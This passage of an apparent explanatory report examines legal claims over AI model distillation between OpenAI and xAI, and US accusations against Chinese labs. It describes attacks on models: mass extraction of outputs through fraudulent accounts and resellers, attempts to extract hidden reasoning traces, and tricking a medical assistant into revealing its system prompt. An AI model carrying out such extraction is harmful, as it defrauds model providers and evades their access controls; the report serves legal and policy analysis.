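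OpenAI has not announced closing any xAI account over distillation. It came closest to imposing a penalty when it decided to stop supplying models to Cursor, citing Musk's testimony.

The two companies have also fought in court over trade secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit on 15 June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take xAI's secrets. Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees, over 60 times the $16,000 it could recover under the cap in the example.

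The small sum at stake is probably a large part of why OpenAI hasn't sued. A suit could also lead a court to rule the clause unenforceable. No court has ruled on it yet, so it still deters customers who don't want to test it, and OpenAI would lose that deterrent. xAI could also demand documents about OpenAI's own use of rivals' models, and Musk, who still has antitrust claims pending against OpenAI, could cite the suit as another attempt to shut out a competitor.

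OpenAI may also lack the evidence. It cited only Musk's words when it explained the Cursor decision, though it would have had good reason to mention any records of xAI accounts sending millions of suspicious requests. Or it may be pursuing the matter privately. It could be in arbitration without any public filing, or could raise distillation in its court-ordered mediation with Musk, but there is no public sign of either.

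## Could OpenAI rely on copyright, trade secret or computer access law?

OpenAI probably couldn't rely on any of the three, based on what Musk admitted. Copyright is the weakest, because no human writes a model's answers and OpenAI gives its customers whatever rights it has in them. Computer access law mainly covers people who get around a barrier, and Musk didn't say that xAI had done so. Trade secret law is the strongest of the three, mostly because courts haven't decided how it applies to distillation. Breach of contract is a stronger claim than any of them if xAI used an OpenAI account.

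OpenAI would still have reasons to rely on more than its contract. Copyright, trade secret and computer access law can apply to a company that never accepted OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI could try to use them to avoid the contract's cap on damages.

### Who owns a model's answers?

For a copyright claim, OpenAI would have to own a valid copyright and show that xAI copied the protected text. Copying would be the easier part to show, because a developer has to store the teacher model's answers word for word before training on them. Authors who sue AI companies complain about the same kind of copying. A June 2026 New York Times article, excerpted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, suggested that copyright may not apply because distillation copies how a system behaves, not its text. That is a fair description of the finished student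 model, but it leaves out the answers stored for training.

Ownership is a bigger problem for OpenAI. Its March 2023 terms assigned its rights in outputs to the customer "subject to your compliance" with them. OpenAI could argue that a customer who built a competing model never received those rights. But it had dropped the condition by the end of 2023, so the argument could cover only xAI's earliest work.

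OpenAI may also have had no copyright in the outputs to assign. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that a prompt alone doesn't normally give users enough control over the result to count as its authors. People can still own what they add, such as their own sentences or a creative selection of AI text.

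OpenAI's best answer is that Thaler disclaimed any human role, whereas OpenAI would point out that its staff chose the training data and shaped how the model answers. In *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017), the Ninth Circuit was willing to assume that the copyright in a program can extend to its output if the program does "the lion's share of the work". GPT does most of the work of answering a question, but nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentences it produces or decided what they would be. The most creative human contribution to a distillation dataset may well be choosing the prompts and filtering the answers, and any copyright in that would belong to whoever built the dataset, possibly xAI.

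### Would training Grok on the answers be fair use?

If a court did find that OpenAI owned the answers, xAI would plead fair use. Courts assess that defence by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. OpenAI could rely on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

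Ross Intelligence built an AI search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. The trial judge found the copying of 2,243 headnotes so clear that no reasonable juror could conclude otherwise.

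The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use because Ross aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used them for a very similar purpose.

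xAI also wanted to compete with the company whose text it used. And it might not help xAI to say that Grok doesn't repeat OpenAI's answers, because Ross's search engine only ever showed users passages from court opinions, not headnotes.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. Ross reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should concern companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market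 Impact Issue* that Ross's AI was not generative and competed more directly with its source than the AI in most other cases. The court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Two trial court rulings from June 2025 are more favourable to developers of generative AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that training would often be unlawful if the model flooded the market with competing works. His reasoning would help OpenAI against xAI, since Grok's answers can replace ChatGPT's.

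None of this helps OpenAI unless it owns a copyright in its models' outputs. That may be harder to establish than it was for Westlaw's headnotes, which people wrote and which a court found original enough only after a hard-fought dispute.

### Is OpenAI's complaint hypocritical?

AI companies defend training on other people's work but object when rivals train on theirs. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint about Chinese distillation with the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle a suit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. OpenAI is open to the same criticism, because authors and news publishers are suing it over its training data.

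OpenAI could reply that its customers agree to a condition when they ask for an answer, whereas a novelist whose book it trained on never made a deal with it. It could add that Grok competes with ChatGPT, while a chatbot isn't a substitute for a novel. Both points have some force, but they apply poorly to journalism. News publishers say that chatbots do replace their articles, and many websites have terms that forbid scraping. Reddit is suing Anthropic for breach of such terms, and a federal judge has ruled that copyright law doesn't displace its claims, according to Crowell & Moring.

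In a copyright claim against xAI, OpenAI would be asking one judge to hold that training a competing product is unfair while defending its own training before another. Authors suing OpenAI would quote any ruling it won. That is a bigger problem for OpenAI than the charge of hypocrisy, which isn't normally a defence to a copyright claim.

xAI could plead fair use much more comfortably, because it needs the defence anyway. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies, including both OpenAI and xAI, over pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). Two publishers and a group of authors have since filed three more suits over Grok, reported in Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

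### Can an ability be secret if OpenAI sells it?

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily work it out. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. To win, the owner must also prove misappropriation, which includes acquiring the secret by "improper means". California has a very similar law.

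A model's parameters and training methods easily qualify as trade secrets, as Sarah Tishler (2026), who litigates such cases, explains in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. But to distill a GPT model, xAI needed only the model's answers, which OpenAI sells to anyone and lets customers publish. It's hard to see how a single answer could be secret on those terms.

OpenAI would do better to claim that the secret is everything the model has learned, which cost billions of dollars to develop and which OpenAI offers only through a service it controls. Reproducing the model's ability requires collecting far more answers than an ordinary customer sees. But OpenAI makes that ability public by advertising how well its models write code, and its customers see this every day.

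A narrower claim, covering only the full reasoning traces of OpenAI's models, might be stronger, because OpenAI hides those traces and could argue that they are secret. But it would have to show that xAI had extracted them, and Musk said nothing about reasoning traces.

### Is repeated querying an improper means?

The federal trade secret statute lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy among the improper means of acquiring a secret. It excludes reverse engineering, which is figuring out how a lawfully obtained product works. xAI would argue that sending a model questions and studying the answers is reverse engineering, and OpenAI would reply that it isn't when the customer has agreed not to use the answers that way.

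Tishler considers this an open question. Some authority from California weighs against OpenAI. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge dismissed a trade secret claim against a defendant that had allegedly reverse engineered software in breach of its licence. The judge held that the breach didn't make reverse engineering an improper means. The competing-model clause also isn't a promise of secrecy, since customers can show GPT's answers to anyone.

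OpenAI's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), from the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Compulife ran a public website for life insurance quotes, and its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the court held that it might well be improper to use a bot to collect more than any human could, comparing this to photographing a hidden site from the air. In 2024 the court upheld a finding of misappropriation.

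Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. It fits a script that collects answers through a personal ChatGPT account fairly well, because OpenAI designed ChatGPT for people. It fits the API much less well, because OpenAI built the API for software and charges by the token. A customer who sends a million requests is using the API as intended, unless he trains a competing model on the answers. The bot in Compulife also copied part of an existing database, while a GPT answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it.

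At least one company has sued over the extraction of a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives its model before the user's question. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, accused its rival Pathway Medical of using a doctor's credentials to gain access and tricking the assistant into revealing its prompt. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether this was misappropriation. A system prompt is a better candidate for a trade secret than a model's ordinary answers, because it is a fixed text that the company wrote and tries to hide.

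If a supplier collected the answers for xAI, trade secret law could still apply, provided xAI knew or had reason to know that the supplier had used improper means. This is an advantage over contract law. Trade secret law wouldn't help much if xAI had downloaded a public dataset, because publication would have left little secrecy to protect.

xAI could also say that it had used OpenAI's models only for validation, a defence that Tishler anticipates. However, acquiring a secret by improper means is unlawful even if the company never uses it, so the defence would mainly reduce the damages. To recover for Grok's improvement, OpenAI would still have to prove that its secrets had shaped the model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* considers this one of the hardest questions in such cases.

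### What happened to xAI's own trade secret suit?

xAI has already tried to use trade secret law against OpenAI, without success. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken Grok's source code and other secrets with them. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it did not "need or want" anyone's trade secrets, and that the suit was meant to bully employees who left xAI. It also said that Xuechen Li, an engineer who had allegedly downloaded source code, never joined OpenAI or transferred the code to it.

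Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. She refused its request for a six-month pause to investigate because xAI should have done that before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

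By the end, xAI's case had narrowed to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had disclosed how it trained Grok 4, and that OpenAI must have known this was secret because a slide was marked "confidential". Lin found that the marking had innocent explanations. She also held that even if Li did disclose secrets, xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received them, and that a company must take some action to acquire a secret. On 15 June she dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI can't file it again. The Straits Times quotes her as saying it would be "futile" for xAI to continue.

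xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July, and OpenAI filed its request for legal fees hours later, Stanciuc reports. The exact amount was $1,041,859.90. To get it, OpenAI has to show both that xAI's claim was baseless and that xAI brought it in bad faith. Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) describes its argument that xAI was trying to discourage employees from joining a rival. OpenAI also says it asked xAI for evidence before the suit and got no answer. Its argument seems strongest for the last complaint, because Lin had by then told xAI what was missing. She does not appear to have ruled on the fees.

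Lin's reasoning about passive receipt wouldn't protect xAI in a distillation case, because a company that sends a model thousands of requests is actively acquiring the answers. But OpenAI would have to meet the same standard of evidence, and it would risk paying xAI's legal fees if a judge thought it had sued in bad faith. OpenAI also might not want courts to read "improper means" broadly, because Apple sued it on 10 July for allegedly getting hardware secrets from Apple employees and recruits.

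### Did xAI get past a barrier?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, though not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test is whether a person may enter that part of the computer, not why he does so. It compared the test to a gate that is either up or down.

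An xAI engineer with a paid OpenAI account would be much like the sergeant in *Van Buren*. The engineer had permission to use the service, and planning to train Grok on the answers wouldn't change that. OpenAI's best reply is that *Van Buren* left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized or only a technical barrier can. But in the Ninth Circuit, breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the federal law. California's own computer crime law uses broader language, but in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) the same court held that it doesn't cover taking data by a forbidden method when the user had permission to take the data.

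*hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) is of limited use to xAI. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit thought this probably didn't violate the CFAA because anyone could see them without logging in, but OpenAI's API requires an account and a key. hiQ also lost in the end. A trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms by scraping and by using fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

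OpenAI would have a much stronger claim if it had blocked xAI and xAI had found a way back in. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Power Ventures switched to new addresses, and the Ninth Circuit held that its access after the letter was unauthorised. Use of a false name or a reseller's account could similarly be evidence that the user knew OpenAI would have refused access. Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI has accused Chinese companies of using unauthorised resellers to evade its controls, but there is no public sign that OpenAI blocked xAI or told it to stop.

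Anthropic might have a better computer access claim against xAI than OpenAI does. If xAI's engineers kept using Claude after Anthropic cut them off, as The Information reported, the facts look a lot like those in *Power Ventures*.

In December 2025, in a copyright case against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated crawlers to stay away, doesn't violate the federal ban on circumventing copyright protections (Sookman 2025). That ban is a different statute from the CFAA, but xAI could cite the ruling to argue that a request to stay out isn't a barrier to access.

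Even with a good CFAA claim, OpenAI couldn't recover much. The law covers costs such as investigating the intrusion and repairing systems, but not revenue from customers lost to a better Grok. Ryanair won a CFAA verdict against Booking.com in 2024, but the judge set it aside in January 2025 because the airline hadn't proved $5,000 of qualifying losses.

### Has any court ruled on distillation?

No American court appears to have decided whether distilling a rival's model is lawful under any of these three laws. Tishler knew of no published decision directly on the subject in May 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. Anthropic calls some distillation "illicit", and *License to Distill*, an analysis on the investment firm Variant's website, takes this to mean that Anthropic considers it illegal. A bill in Congress would authorise sanctions for such distillation only against foreign entities,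 so it wouldn't give OpenAI a claim against xAI.

The lack of rulings doesn't show that judges would approve of distillation. Many of the companies accused of it are in China, where American judgments are hard to enforce, and AI companies' contracts send many disputes to private arbitration.

If OpenAI sued xAI, it would probably add a trade secret claim to its contract claim and leave copyright out. It would have to file the trade secret claim within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have. A court could decide that Grok's refusals of December 2023, which cited OpenAI's policy, should have alerted OpenAI, and a claim about the first version of Grok would then expire in December 2026. Claims about later versions could expire later, but xAI would argue that those versions were part of the same misappropriation, which the law treats as a single claim.

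## What does the United States accuse Chinese AI companies of, and what has it done?

American AI companies and federal agencies accuse Chinese developers of using false accounts and resellers to collect millions of answers from American models, then training rival models on those answers. The US government calls this adversarial distillation. By early December 2026, the government had raised the matter with Beijing and published detailed accusations, but it does not appear to have punished any Chinese company for the practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distill, and people familiar with two of the Chinese companies say this has slowed those companies down.

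### OpenAI's memo about DeepSeek

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI made the accusation formally on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It wrote of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences.

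*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, treats this as an allegation of theft. OpenAI worded its claim more carefully, saying it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models (Defense One, 2026), which leaves open how well the attempts worked.

The passages quoted in the press don't give the number of accounts or requests, or explain how OpenAI connected the activity to DeepSeek. OpenAI has its own records, but outsiders can't check its claim. It also had an interest in telling Congress that a much cheaper competitor owed its success to OpenAI.

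### Anthropic's figures

Eleven days later, Anthropic published a much more specific accusation. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | Why Anthropic blames that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Details of the requests led to specific researchers |
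| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Details of the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Technical traces, and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are also less than a fifth of the 800,000 R1 answers it used to fine-tune its own smaller models. Running a 10,000-question test 15 times would produce as many exchanges, so the number alone doesn't rule out ordinary benchmarking. The content of the requests is better evidence, because Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning behind them. That is useful for making training data but would be a strange way to test a model.

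The MiniMax figure is harder to interpret, because some of the 13 million exchanges may have been everyday programming. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was still running, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company distilling Claude would do that, but so would a company whose programmers wanted the best coding tool, and US agencies later said that MiniMax used Claude for its own software development. Anthropic says it looked for huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, but it doesn't say how many of the exchanges were like that.

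The 24,000 accounts are stronger evidence of unauthorised access than of distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a company there would break Anthropic's rules even if it used an account only to correct its English.

Anthropic published one sample prompt, which it wrote to resemble the real ones, but no request logs. It said other companies had in some cases seen the same activity on their own platforms, but it didn't name them. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three accused companies had replied publicly by publication. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the issue because it supports controls on exporting chips to China. It used the report to argue that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so doesn't show that the controls are failing.

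Google has reported similar activity. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said xAI had too, in written testimony for a House committee hearing on 16 April. Two weeks later, Musk told the jury in Oakland that AI companies generally distill each other.

### Sharing information between rivals

A developer that Anthropic shuts out can go to OpenAI or Google, so the American companies would each benefit from sharing what they find. They share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report from April that the members share little about distillation because they aren't sure how much antitrust law allows.

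Their worry is understandable, because competitors who exchange information about customers and then refuse the same ones can look like a cartel, even if their reasons are good. According to Just Security, sharing narrow technical information, such as the signs of a fraudulent network, would probably survive a legal challenge, but cautious company lawyers will block it unless there is official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued such guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks in 2014, and the Law Reform Institute has asked them to do the same for distillation.

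### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, a week before Musk's answer, the White House adopted the companies' accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, sent a memorandum called NSTM-4 to the heads of government departments. According to Asia Times, he wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

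Kratsios named no companies, so nobody outside the government can check the claim against a particular model. He said the government had its own information, but his description resembles what Anthropic had published two months earlier. It's unclear how much the government had learned independently.

He wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can match it on some benchmarks at a lower cost. He was also concerned that distillation can remove a model's security protections and what Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* describes as mechanisms meant to keep its answers truthful and ideologically neutral.

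NSTM-4 orders very little. In it, Kratsios committed the government to telling American companies who was distilling their models and how, helping those companies coordinate, working with them on best practices, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank memo, criticizes him for not saying what those ways might be or how the government would enforce them. He also left out chips, which a company needs to train on the answers it collects. He accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, including in developing open-weight models.

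According to press reports that Just Security cites, the State Department told American diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it also sent Beijing a formal message. GovExec (2026) reports that a presidential memo in June directed the defence secretary, the head of the National Security Agency and other officials to work with AI companies to protect their models from theft and copying, with distillation as one of the concerns.

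The accusations also became more specific. In July, a top White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, about seven times the number it reported in February, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

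### The September advisory

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, which helps protect American computer networks, made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The agencies say the six companies extracted "billions of tokens" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier.

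The agencies say DeepSeek distilled Grok 4 and Moonshot distilled Grok Code Fast-1, a coding model, so the government counts xAI among the victims.

The agencies claim more than the companies or Kratsios had. They call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, not a supplement to it. They also say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the distillation, but they don't say Beijing directed it.

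For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists many models and skills but doesn't explain how the agencies traced the requests. They may have good intelligence that they can't publish, but some of the dates they did publish are hard to reconcile. They say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list. The list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which weren't released until August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September.

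The most likely explanation is a careless mistake about dates. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 through 2025 and could have trained the later ones on output from all of these models. If so, the accusation may be right about V3, but the list is little evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1, the model that started the argument.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. A company can train on that model's answers without an OpenAI account, so it's an odd entry in a list of malicious distillation.

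The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek got by distillation. The figure is incomplete, and DeepSeek says in its technical report that it covers only the final training run. But the price of the answers DeepSeek took from other models can't be a large part of what's missing. Ten billion tokens at $10 per million would cost $100,000, or about 2% of $5.6 million. The agencies have a better argument if they mean that distillation saved DeepSeek much of the research it would otherwise have needed, but they don't estimate how much.

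They recommend that American companies watch for suspicious patterns of use and share what they find. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This could work, but it's risky for ordinary customers. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member who testified at Musk's trial, had told senators in April that many defences against distillation would also flag legitimate use. A wrongly suspected customer would be paying for answers the company had deliberately made worse, and might never find out.

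### The bill in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would give the government a procedure for naming and punishing foreign distillers. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, after shifting primary responsibility from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

The bill would work in stages:

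1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would determine which companies from "countries of concern" had extracted capabilities from American models, and which services had supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. A report would go to Congress 30 days later, with yearly updates for three years, and the government would publish a list of the attackers.
3. A committee of officials would vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List. American firms need a licence to export controlled technology to a company on that list.
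4. The president could also freeze a company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it.

The department would also set up a confidential channel for AI companies to report what they had seen. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the spending at $35 million through 2031.

The asset freezes would be optional, which Just Security sees as a strength because the president could offer not to impose them if a Chinese company stopped. It also acknowledges the worry that the United States has often threatened to act on Chinese intellectual property theft and then done little.

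Critics think the bill defines the offence too loosely because it relies on breaches of terms of service, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. AI companies write those terms and often change them, so a company could widen the range of conduct that leads to federal sanctions by editing its contract. The critics would rather the bill require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

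They also say the government could put a company on the public list with little evidence beyond American AI companies' accusations, and they want it to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists. That seems reasonable, because the American companies have published little evidence so far and the September advisory contained errors.

Supporters of the bill find it too weak in places. IAPS points out that it wouldn't stop federal agencies from using the distilled models or address the antitrust problem. The bill also doesn't classify distillation as trade secret theft, a classification that would make another sanctions law available.

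H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Congress could attach it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. A separate bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

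### Has the government punished anyone?

The Commerce Department can already add companies to the Entity List without a new law. As of mid-October, the department had not done so over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), and Hansen was still calling for it a month later. The department had listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, but for allegedly helping China's military. Z.ai kept releasing competitive models afterwards, so a listing may not be much of a threat.

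Diplomacy may explain some of the delay. O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* quotes an outside researcher who thought in April that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a visit to Beijing in May. The two were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November. Sanctions would also hurt some American firms. Just Security notes that cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and that companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using those models.

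Zhou also lists procurement bans among Washington's measures, but these affect who buys Chinese models, not how Chinese companies train them. The clearest action against distillation has come from American AI companies. In October, Anthropic stopped customers from editing earlier turns of a conversation in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning, and it separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones.

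### How Chinese developers use American answers

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, provides evidence from sources other than American companies and officials. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese researchers openly describing how they trained on American models' outputs.

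In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents.

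A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a Chinese team can make one expensive request to an American model, asking it a hard question, and then train on the answer as often as it likes. Reuters also reported that Chinese companies now sell software that automates the process and that specialist workers prepare the material.

These documents are good evidence because the people who did the work wrote them, but they describe something much milder than the September advisory does. Ten thousand examples is a tiny dataset, and Toner told the Senate that AI companies generally accept academic distillation if the researchers aren't building a commercial rival. Alibaba is a rival, so its paper is the most damaging of the three, but it doesn't show the false accounts and enormous volumes that American officials complain about.

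An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents is more alarming because it concerns military use. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Even a small dataset could matter if it taught a military system something specific.

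### Have the defences slowed China down?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to collect answers from their models. Separately, a US rule on computing power took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres in other countries, so they could use them without importing them. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). By comparison, xAI says it used 200,000 GPUs to train Grok 4.

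Reuters reported on 26 November that US chip curbs and a crackdown on distillation were affecting Chinese developers. The Business Times published the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) adds details about Moonshot.

| Company | Effect of limits on distillation | Effect of limits on computing power |
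|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partly responsible for GLM-5.5 missing its planned November release | Could delay GLM-5.5 from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Slowed its work; it has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead | Could double the gap between major releases to a year or more, and delay Kimi K4 to around mid-2027, if it loses all its overseas computing |

The effects in the middle column had already happened, while those in the last column were forecasts about a week-old rule. Moonshot's forecast also assumes that the company loses all overseas access, but it was trying to rent more capacity in Europe. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

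All of this comes from anonymous sources, and only one of them made the claim about GLM-5.5 and distillation. Large training projects run late for many reasons, and someone close to a company might prefer to blame American policy. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. If that is true, the company can still make progress while its access to American models' answers shrinks.

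Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta shows that tightening defences at only some companies has limited effect. The person who described the switch said Google's and Meta's latest models had become attractive substitutes. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The two kinds of restriction also affect each other. A company with fewer chips has more reason to want a rival's answers, and Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut chip controls in this way. But Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. Its argument is stronger for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning on purchased answers, because fine-tuning needs far fewer chips.

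### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official said the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and was open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitments. This account comes from one side, and neither government's agency responded to Reuters.

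Beijing does encourage distillation, mostly to make AI cheap enough for China's factories. Reuters found no government document instructing companies to distill American models.

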